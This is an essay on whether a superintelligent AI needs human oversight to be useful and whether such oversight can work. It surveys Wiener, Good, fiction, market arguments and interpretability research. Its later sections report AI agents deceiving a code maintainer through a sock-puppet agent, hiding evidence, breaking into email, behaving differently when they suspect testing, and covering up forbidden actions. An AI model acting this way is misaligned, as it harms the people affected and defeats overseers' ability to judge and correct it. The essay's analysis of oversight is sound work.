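# Whether a superintelligent AI needs human oversight to be useful, and whether such oversight is possible

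## The claim and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor a system, judge what it does, and can change or stop it accordingly. It is an ordinary safety measure for AI in hospitals and vehicles. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that the EU's AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems. A harder dispute concerns superintelligence, an AI not yet built that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people hold that such a machine would be worth having only under human direction. Others reply that human direction would have no real effect once the machine was far enough ahead, or that people could do well without directing it.

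The dispute turns on two theses.

- Necessity: a superintelligence can be useful to people only if people who understand human needs oversee it.
- Impossibility: a large enough gap in cognitive capacity between the system and its overseers makes that oversight empty.

Oversight is empty when people still monitor the system and sign off on its work, but their judgments no longer track what it is doing or no longer affect it. The claim that oversight is necessary concerns what an AI needs in order to serve people, while the claim that oversight is impossible concerns what people are able to do, so evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other. For example, if a weak judge catches a strong system's mistakes in an experiment, that counts against impossibility, but it doesn't show whether people would have been worse off without the judge.

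If both theses are true, then once the gap is large enough, a superintelligence could be useful only with oversight that nobody can give, so there would be no reason to build it. But a system might greatly exceed the best humans before the gap is large enough to make oversight impossible. Together, the two theses rule out only systems past that threshold, so how much they rule out depends on where the threshold lies.

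If only necessity is true, people should build the system together with its oversight, and the remaining problems are practical ones of who oversees, with what tools and at what cost. If only impossibility is true, a superintelligence might serve people very well, but nobody could correct one that did not. The outcome would then depend on the system's own values, which its builders would have to get right before it starts to act. If both theses are false, oversight is possible but a superintelligence could be useful without it, though oversight may still be worthwhile as a precaution.

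### The terms

A *superintelligence* would have to be much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including diagnosing illness and finding loopholes in contracts. A pocket calculator does not qualify because, although it beats every human at long division, it can do nothing else.

The *capability gap* is the difference in cognitive capacity between a system and its overseers. For example, a four-year-old playing cards with an adult can watch every card being played and not realize that the adult is losing on purpose. Gaps differ in kind as well as size, since a system may be faster than its overseers, know more, or follow reasoning that they cannot.

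*Oversight* takes both judgment and power. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals can judge that the learner is going too fast and brake. A passenger in the back seat may see the danger just as well but can only shout. Gaube and colleagues say that a person overseeing AI needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, which creates only an illusion of human control.

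Their framework measures oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and it lists three increasingly demanding ways of doing so. People may take over when the system fails, detect its errors and decide whether to override it, or reach what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and the system together do better than either alone. Synergy requires people to leave the system alone when it is right. This is hard to picture with a superintelligence, because if the system is nearly always right, an overseer who cannot pick out the rare errors will do more damage by intervening than by doing nothing. The framework is also narrower than the necessity thesis, because a system may do no harm and still fail to give people what they need.

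A system is *interpretable* if people can understand its workings, its reasons or its results, and it is important to specify which. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the patient can understand the result, because his fever goes down. He can also understand the reasons if the doctor explains that the infection is bacterial. Neither of them understands the workings, which are the brain activity behind the doctor's decision, but patients don't need to. A system is *interactable* if people can ask it for things, question it and correct it, and it responds accordingly. A tailor is interactable because a customer can ask him for a jacket, ask why the shoulder pulls, have him let it out, and get a jacket that fits. A vending machine takes orders but can't answer questions or be corrected.

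*Useful* means actually serving people's needs, not just appearing to. A garage that disconnects a car's brake warning light satisfies the customer but leaves the brakes worn. This difference matters more as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer widens, because an overseer who judges by appearances will approve work that only looks useful.

### Understanding people and understanding the system

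"Understanding" in this dispute can mean understanding the task or understanding the AI system, and an overseer may have either without the other. Gaube and colleagues discuss an AI tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A senior radiologist who audits its output knows what a patient with a head injury needs and can see that the tool has missed a bleed, but may have no idea why. A developer who tracks the tool's performance over many scans can notice that it is getting worse and retrain it, but could not read a single scan. A hospital employs both because the radiologist alone could not fix the cause of bad results, and the developer alone would not know what counts as an improvement.

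As the capability gap grows, the system becomes harder to understand, but people still know as much as before about pain, hunger or what they want for their children. The necessity thesis relies mainly on people's knowledge of human needs, and the impossibility thesis mainly on their ignorance of the system, so a person can hold both without contradiction. The two kinds of understanding are not fully separate, because knowledge of human needs helps an overseer only where the results are interpretable. The radiologist, for example, can find the missed bleed because she can read the scan herself.

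### Wiener, Samuel and Good

This argument goes back to the first generation of computer scientists. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). But he also said that year that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

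Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the first detailed account of why a switch might fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but may come to understand it too late, like a driver who learns of an obstacle after hitting it. He was rejecting the inference that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. Even if some action would stop the machine, people must also know when to take it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. He also described a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt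 on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

This argument does not require a superintelligence. Wiener wrote that machines may outrun people at a task without surpassing human intelligence in any way, and the bottle factory is not intelligent. His evidence came from checkers programs, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and which in his view had already escaped completely effective control. Because the problem is speed, people could in principle solve it by slowing the machine down. Slowing it down would not help overseers who could not follow the machine's reasoning at any speed, so Wiener's first argument supports only part of the impossibility thesis.

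Wiener's second argument is closer to the rest of the claim. People want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help them, and also obedient. Wiener thought these wishes conflict, and wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was a clever Greek philosopher, slave to a less intelligent Roman, who must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener mostly asserted the conflict rather than proving it, and the word "complete" leaves room for a helper who is very intelligent and fairly obedient. The example is still a good one, because a master who relied on the philosopher's advice could have left him most of the decisions without the philosopher ever disobeying an order.

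Wiener then drew a conditional conclusion. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". In this case, only impossibility is true, and the outcome depends on the purpose the builders give the machine. Wiener was not hopeful that they would get it right either. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts that, in a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, he predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask. In 1960 he imagined a machine that learned to wage nuclear war from war games and won on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

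He did not conclude that people were bound to lose control. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that machines may help people but would place "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". Together, these remarks describe oversight as hard work that people are tempted to skip.

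Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a checkers program that learned from play, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. If Samuel was right, a machine may outperform people without ever having purposes of its own, and it is confused to talk of machines dominating people.

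Samuel's reply answers less of Wiener's argument than it appears to. The bottle factory has no will, and its only intention is the one its owner gave it. The owner is ruined by a subsidiary consequence that he did not foresee or notice in time, and Samuel's account allows for such consequences. Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. He also observed that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he believed they would always be far simpler than the brain, and that this difference had shrunk a great deal by 1981, which helps Wiener's side. Two decades without a catastrophe did not test either thesis, because the machines were well below human ability at most things.

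In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This definition is slightly stricter than "nearly all cognitive tasks". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

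That proviso is awkward because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it must cooperate before they control it. If it does, its help may let them oversee something far more capable than themselves, an idea that returns in modern methods of scalable oversight. Otherwise, they would need some other way to tell good advice from bad. In a 1959 lecture, which Pablo Stafforini reproduces on his website, Good had emphasized the machine's values. He wrote that the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He expected to do this by training an artificial neural network through reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child, rather than by writing out rules. Samuel's idea of intentions specified in advance fits such a machine poorly.

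Good also valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, which one estimate put at at least £100,000 million, but he added that "the sign is uncertain". He still wanted one built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

No superintelligent AI exists yet, although forecasters give a substantial probability to one before 2030. A superintelligence would have to be far ahead of humans in nearly every field. In December 2026, the strongest AI systems are ahead of human experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but in others they make mistakes that an ordinary person would not. All the direct evidence on the two theses therefore comes from cases where the gap in ability between overseer and system is narrow, or is wide in only one field. A person who cannot follow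 a system's proof can still catch its mistakes in subjects he knows well, but he would lose that advantage if the system were ahead of him in nearly everything.

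## The argument that an AI people cannot understand or direct is not worth building

The most direct argument for the necessity thesis starts from what people want an AI for.

1. An AI is worth building only if it benefits people.
2. People benefit only from what they can ask for, recognise and use.
3. People can ask for, recognise and use what a system offers only if the system is interpretable and interactable.
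4. So a system that is neither interpretable nor interactable is not worth building.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Because premise 3 requires both properties, the premises also support a stronger conclusion, that a system lacking either one would not be worth building. This is a reason to be suspicious of the premises, since a dictionary cannot answer questions or take correction from its reader, yet it is worth having.

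### Testing the premises

Few people would reject premise 1, but it should specify that the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks and go to people in general. A system that made its owner rich by ruining his neighbours would benefit him, but they would have no reason to want it built.

Premise 2 is false as it stands. People took aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and most people who take it today have never heard the explanation. They can still ask for it and notice that the headache has gone. An unconscious accident victim can do neither, but he still benefits from surgery. A defender of the premise can reply that somebody else does both for him, since the surgeon knows what he needs and can see whether he is recovering.

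A harder case for the argument is one where people benefit from something without anybody knowing it. Suppose a town replaces its old water pipes because they leak, and nobody ever realises that the old pipes were also putting lead in the water. The town's children are healthier, although nobody asked for that or recognised it. But if the pipes had not leaked, the town would have had no reason to pay for new ones until somebody found the lead. The builders of an AI also have to decide beforehand whether to build it, so premise 2 works better as the claim that people have good reason to build an AI only if they, or somebody acting for them, can tell whether it will benefit them.

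Premise 3 depends on what people need in order to tell whether an AI is useful. The history of aspirin suggests that they don't need to know how it works, and for some tasks they can check a result without following the reasoning behind it. But they do need results that mean something to them, and they need to be able to say what they want and correct the system when it gets things wrong. Saying what they want may itself be hard. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, compares people instructing a superintelligence to ants instructing people.

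Correction is more important with a superintelligence than with a drug. Aspirin does much the same thing in the millionth patient as in the first thousand, so a good record is good evidence that it will keep working. A superintelligence would work out what to do in each new situation, including situations that no test had covered, so its record would be weaker evidence. A patient who reacts badly to aspirin can also simply stop taking it, whereas a superintelligence might try to persuade people not to stop using it.

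A system that nobody could correct might still be worth building if its builders had good grounds to trust its values before they switched it on. Wiener was thinking of this case when he wrote that people had better be sure of the machine's purpose. With these revisions, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that an AI is not worth building if people can neither judge and correct what it does nor trust it on other grounds. That is hard to deny, but it does not establish the necessity thesis, because it leaves open whether people could have such grounds for trust.

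### Golem XIV and the metahumans

In Stanisław Lem's science fiction book *Golem XIV* (1981), the United States spends $276 billion on computers meant to serve as supreme military strategists, but finds that it cannot direct them. The builders leave the machines free to think but give them fixed values, such as the national interest and obedience to the President. Officials dismiss a professor who warns that such a computer may come to question every principle people have instilled in it. Golem XII then refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and it does not give way when they threaten to dismantle it. Another machine, Honest Annie, stops answering questions.

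The Pentagon eventually lends Golem XIV to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on human beings and their evolution until it breaks off contact for reasons nobody learns. Visitors can question it but cannot correct it. The book's instructions for them, reproduced on Lem's official website (Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*), warn that the machine's intentions are "largely unknown to us" and explain that the organisers settle the topic of a session weeks ahead, in consultation with Golem.

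Golem XIV was a bad purchase for the Pentagon, but it may not have been bad for people. The work it refused included drawing up annual plans for nuclear attack, and another of the machines told a committee of Congress that universal disarmament was the best guarantee of peace. Many readers will think the machines served people better by refusing than they would have by obeying. If so, that was luck, because the builders did not know what the machines would come to care about and could not have talked them out of an enthusiasm for nuclear war. The story is therefore a poor illustration of premise 2, since people may have benefited from something they had not asked for. It is a good illustration of the repaired argument, because nobody had reason to expect that benefit when the money was spent.

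Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a happier arrangement in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in *Nature* that he renamed "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*). The superior minds in it are metahumans rather than AIs. Their parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. Metahumans exchange their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use, and the translations they publish in journals puzzle even the most brilliant humans. The story takes the form of an editorial in one of those journals, written 25 years after a human last submitted original research to it.

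Human scientists in the story have taken up interpretation instead. Some decipher metahuman papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old work. Others take metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them. A third group studies a huge metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a portable neutrino detector. Metahumans made the detector too, and no human can explain it.

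These people do not understand how metahuman science works or most of the reasons behind it, and they have no say in its direction. Yet the editorial states that "No one denies the many benefits of metahuman science". If the story is coherent, as it seems to be, then people can benefit from minds they do not direct, and premise 3 is false.

But Chiang supplied conditions that take the place of oversight. In his story, metahumans are the children of ordinary humans, the economy is one of abundance, and the two groups do not compete for anything. The builders of a superintelligence would have to bring about similar conditions themselves. The story's editorial also describes a possible therapy that would let adults raise their own minds, step by step, to the metahuman level. Ordinary people might want this more than anything else, but metahumans might never think of looking for it, because their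 advantages tend to leave them unaware of human concerns. So people who cannot direct a superior mind may still benefit greatly from it without getting what they would have asked for first.

### Whether a useful superintelligence would have to be a limited one

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argued that it is a bad bet to speed up AI development now in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair the climate. Some enthusiasts favor this approach even though it would use a lot of energy and water. She made the argument in the draft of *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter that Springer published in 2025.

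She began by denying that intelligence is a single scale with superintelligence at the top. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, each suited to the animal's way of life, and an ability that helps one of them might only burden another. So even if people know that a machine would be very intelligent, they also have to know whether its intelligence would suit their problems.

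Next she considered a machine with the highest possible ability of every kind, which she thought would be of little use for urgent problems. Nobody knew how to build one, and it would need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change might arrive too late. To be useful in the foreseeable future, a superintelligence would have to be a more limited system that worked on human problems, on human timescales and with the resources people have. Like every intelligent creature we know of, it would have to pick out what is relevant and ignore the rest.

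This leaves builders with a dilemma, because limiting a system so that it is useful to people may accidentally remove the abilities that would have let it find what people had missed, while a system left free might choose goals that are bad for people. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, de Villiers-Botha argued that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, and that a system able to solve problems beyond human reach would have to be free to set its own goals. Even a system that started out with good values might not keep them. Her argument, if correct, weakens the remaining defence of a system that nobody can correct, which is that its builders might know its values well enough to trust it.

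She also doubted that the largest problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist.

Part of her case depended on what AI could not do when she wrote. The draft describes current systems as having "surprising cognitive deficits", citing work from 2019 to 2024, and treats it as an open question whether existing methods could lead even to human-level AI. It also states that fluency in language is no good reason to expect scientific creativity or social skills. Some of this is now out of date. Systems that grew out of language models have since done creative work of the highest order, at least in mathematics. Mills (2026),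 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for the news site Axios that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped to produce hundreds of other proofs.

Other parts of the chapter have held up better. According to Mills, even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Mathematical results, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also do nothing to persuade a government to give up coal. The chapter's warnings about misalignment, where a system fails to do what its designers intended, are more relevant now than when de Villiers-Botha wrote them.

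The proof does weaken her dilemma. A system working on a human problem, within a human timescale and with finite computing, found what the best mathematicians had missed, so the limits did not remove the ability that people wanted. But mathematics is an easy case for limits, because a mathematical problem defines exactly what counts as a solution. With climate change, people would also have to tell the system which measures they could accept, and they might rule out the only one that works. Her limits are also different from oversight, since a system that works only on human problems, within a human timescale and with finite computing, could still be impossible to correct.

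### The argument from the market

Some writers go beyond the question of whether people should build an AI they cannot direct. They argue that people will not build one, or at least will not buy one, because an uncontrollable product is a bad product.

The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). A domestic robot has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty, and cooks the family cat, because it does not grasp that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. One such incident would be a disaster for every company selling domestic robots, so they all have a strong incentive to make sure their machines understand what people care about, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Russell did not conclude that the market would solve the problem by itself. Much of the book argues that the standard way of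 building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective, becomes dangerous as machines become more capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect companies to give an AI important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. In one of their examples, somebody sends a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned, so it will never be in charge of anything larger. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be worth using in business. Because bad systems would drop out at each stage, their argument does not depend on a single scandal, as Russell's example does.

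*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. That argument usually assumes systems that pursue a goal by every effective means, including seizing resources, but Grace pointed out that customers may not want such systems. Employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules to workers who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A machine could tidy a house through a very large number of fixed responses, with no tendency to look for strange new ways of making houses tidy. If relentless pursuit of a goal leads to terrible results whenever the goal is slightly wrong, it will also cause customers smaller disappointments along the way, and they will buy less relentless systems instead.

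The incentives these writers describe are real, and they probably explain why most products work tolerably well. They are strongest in a case like the cat, where the failure is obvious and the customer both suffers from it and knows whose machine caused it. But Grace added that the market would give AI as much independence as suits buyers, which is probably more than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people. For example, a company that uses an AI to win customers from its rivals has little reason to object if the AI does so by deceiving the public.

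### Apparent usefulness

Buyers can respond only to what they notice, so they choose the product that seems most useful, as the owner of the car with the disconnected warning light did. The same weakness arises earlier, when AI systems are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the method at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two men described the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score, whether or not the model has helped anyone. Hinton added that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

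When the most helpful answers also get the highest scores, people cannot tell from a model's good behaviour whether it is pursuing high scores or real help. The difference shows only when graders prefer something the user does not need. Suppose the graders of a medical model give higher marks to confident answers, and a patient's test results are inconclusive. A model that pursues high scores will give him a definite diagnosis, while one that pursues real help will tell him that nobody knows yet.

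Training on those marks makes definite diagnoses more likely, even when they are worse for the patients. A company can reduce the problem by hiring doctors as graders, but even doctors can reward only what they notice. Training for high scores will therefore produce systems that serve their users only to the extent that the graders want, and can recognise, what the users need.

Christiano also described a model that tried to influence a person's impressions directly. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. The person who maintained the code was an obstacle. According to Field, the agent hid the evidence of its actions and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. It also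 broke into the maintainer's email. This is an unwelcome counterexample to the view that a fluent system need not have social skills. People did discover the deception, but the agent had tried to undermine the judgment of the person responsible for keeping bad code out.

A defender of the market argument could answer that companies will build better tests because customers will eventually notice disappointing products. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano partly agreed, expecting better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hoped AI systems would themselves find the solution. This hope resembles Good's proviso that the machine should tell people how to control it, and it has the same difficulty, because people would have to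 know whether to believe the machine's advice.

In another of the lectures, he said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Newsweek). This is a problem for the gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because good conduct in small jobs is evidence of good conduct in large ones only if the system would behave the same way when more is at stake. The robot that steals paperclips fails early because it does not realise that anyone will mind. A more capable robot would realise this and pay for the paperclips, whatever it intended to do later.

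The market therefore protects people better when failures show up quickly. At the first steep hill, the car owner discovers that his brakes are faulty, and the garage loses a customer. But an AI that gave millions of people slightly bad financial advice for twenty years, or advice that was good for them and bad for everyone else, might never lose a customer. The case for AI risk that Grace questions includes a more extreme example, in which an AI whose only aim is to maximise a company's revenue serves the company well and keeps its sales high for some time, until it has enough influence to pursue that aim in ways that openly harm society.

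### Building first and finding out afterwards

The market argument also assumes that companies know whether they can control a system before they build it. With current methods, they mostly find out what a model can do and whether they can restrain it by testing it after training. By then, they have already spent the money and the model exists.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that rapid advances in reasoning have made these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Her sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be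 more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company contradicted them on the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Competition helps explain why companies go ahead without knowing whether they can control what they build. Gibbs reports that Christiano attributed this to the attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" and warned of a race to the bottom among developers. Each company may believe that an uncontrollable AI is worthless and still train the next model, because it does not expect its rivals to wait and hopes to solve the problem of control in time.

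The same report supports the usefulness argument in one respect. The companies are holding these models back, even though they could presumably charge a great deal for them. Many of the people who know the models best think selling them would be a mistake because nobody can reliably control them. This is roughly what one would expect from Russell's example, and it is happening before any public catastrophe on the scale people fear.

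But a company may still use a model it does not sell. One option under debate is to reserve the most powerful models for internal work and let outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased model, so a system can be valuable to people even while its makers consider it unfit for release. That counts against the idea that a system must be fully under control before anyone can benefit from it. It also gives companies a reason to keep building such systems even if they can never sell them.

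Keeping a model off the market does not prevent it from causing harm either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Customers could not have prevented that attack by refusing to buy the models, because they had not been released.

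## What people have to understand: the workings, the reasons or the results

If an AI is worth building only when people can judge what it does or have other grounds to trust it, it matters how much they have to understand about it. They may know how the system computes its answers, follow the reasons it gives, or be able to tell whether the answers are right. They can do any one of these without the others.

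A person can understand how an answer was produced, the reasons for it, or whether it is correct, without understanding all three. A programmer who writes a chess program that looks twenty moves ahead knows how it chooses a move, but may be unable to say what a bishop sacrifice is for or whether it is sound. A client can follow every step of a financial adviser's case for buying a share without knowing whether the price will rise or whether the adviser's commission influenced the advice. If a stranger tells a man the forgotten combination of his safe, the man can confirm it by opening the door, even though he has no idea how the stranger knew it.

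If the man only wants to open the safe, the result is enough. But he would be wise to ask how the stranger knew the combination before inviting him to stay the night, because knowing it is very little evidence that the stranger can be trusted. People using a superintelligence would sometimes want a single answer they could test, and would sometimes have to decide how far to trust the system with things they could not test.

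### The workings

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for studying the workings. Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do, but a language model is grown through training, which produces billions of numbers whose roles nobody designed, so its developers cannot predict when it will misbehave. He argues that they cannot find out by questioning the model, any more than they could find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He wants a tool like an MRI scan that would show tendencies to lie or seek power, whatever the model said.

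Researchers at Anthropic have begun to identify the workings of AI models. In one medium-sized model they found more than 30 million *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, though they suspect that even a small model has a billion or more. They can also trace how features affect each other. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

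Amodei bet that a reliable scan of AI models would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first.

Others doubt that such a scan would ever be reliable enough for a superintelligence. They grant that a model's internal processing would be harder to fake than its words. But the tools miss part of what a model computes, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. It is also much easier to show that a model contains a plan to deceive than to show that it contains none, since the plan could be in the part that nobody has decoded. A very capable system might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not read them. The doubters still consider interpretability research worth doing as one imperfect safeguard among several, and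 they admit that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

Research in 2026 fits this more modest view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

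Tools that partly reveal a model's workings have become more useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn a snapshot of another's internal activity into English text, and a second to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. The better the rebuilt snapshot, the more information the text must carry. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful texts, so the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

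In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the models' answers, and not at their workings, might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

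### Plausible and faithful reasons

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the listener, and *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. The financial adviser may cite a company's earnings when he would have recommended the share for the commission alone. His explanation is plausible and may be a good argument, but it is not faithful.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. On hard problems this text is probably informative, because the model uses it to store intermediate steps. But Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people will see less of a model's reasoning as checking it becomes more important.

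A model may also be unable to give a full account of itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that language models can put into words and reason with a small set of their internal representations, while a much larger volume of their processing is automatic. Similarly, a woman can explain why she chose one flat over another, but not how she recognised her brother at the station. A model that leaves out most of its processing is therefore not necessarily hiding anything.

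Unfaithful reasons do no harm when people can check every step. If a mathematician thinks of a theorem in a dream and works out a proof afterwards, the proof is valid even though it doesn't describe how he found the theorem. Faithfulness matters when the listener has to trust a step he can't check. The client cannot check the adviser's forecast of next year's earnings, so he needs to know whether the adviser believes it.

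### Whether scientists need to interpret AI

Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argued that scientists will not be able to understand how AI reaches its conclusions, and do not need to. He gave an example from his own field, particle physics. Top quarks are unstable, so physicists have to recognise them from the particles they decay into. The traditional method looks for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated collisions, without being given any of this theory, does significantly better.

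Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thought this extra performance was the whole point of using the network, and that the part people cannot interpret would keep growing. Symmetry and good notation make physics easier for human minds, and a machine might have more powerful concepts with no human equivalent. He wrote that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, so people should not expect machines to be able to explain things to them.

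The researcher Anna Golubeva disagreed completely with Schwartz. Her *On interpretability in AI* (2022) describes a model that learned to classify X-ray images from one laboratory. It worked well on that laboratory's images but poorly on another's, and investigators found that it relied largely on the markers that laboratories put in the margins. After they corrected this, its performance still varied with the imaging device and the patient's age and ethnicity. Golubeva argued that people who do not understand what determines a model's output must either use it only where they already know the answers or take a risk that science should not accept.

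Her example is a serious problem for Schwartz, whose network also learned from a single source, a simulation that may differ from a real collider in ways nobody has noticed. But the example only partly supports her conclusion. The bad results at the second laboratory would have been enough to stop anyone using the model there. People needed to know what the model was responding to only to find the cause of those results and fix it.

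Schwartz made the better forecast. He looked forward to reading research papers generated by AI, while Golubeva thought language models were far from writing a coherent one. Four years later, AI systems are writing papers that solve famous problems. But these papers count against his claim that any hope of understanding AI will fade, because they are written in ordinary mathematical language that experts can read. Golubeva had answered the remark about explanations by pointing out that people build the machines and can engineer them to communicate. This has largely worked in mathematics, because a proof is a set of reasons, but the network that identifies top quarks outputs only a classification, without reasons.

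### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, wanted to require that an AI's reasons be understandable to people. Michie and Johnston (1984) devoted a chapter of *The creative computer* to his idea of a "human window", the range within which people can follow a machine's knowledge.

Chess endgames show what he meant. One program can play an endgame perfectly by looking up the best move for every position in a table, which takes an enormous memory and almost no calculation. Another can store almost nothing and search through millions of continuations. A person can do neither, and relies instead on a moderate number of remembered patterns and a little calculation. Machine knowledge falls inside the window if it takes roughly that form. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino used this trade-off between memory and time to suggest what a machine's representations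 would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

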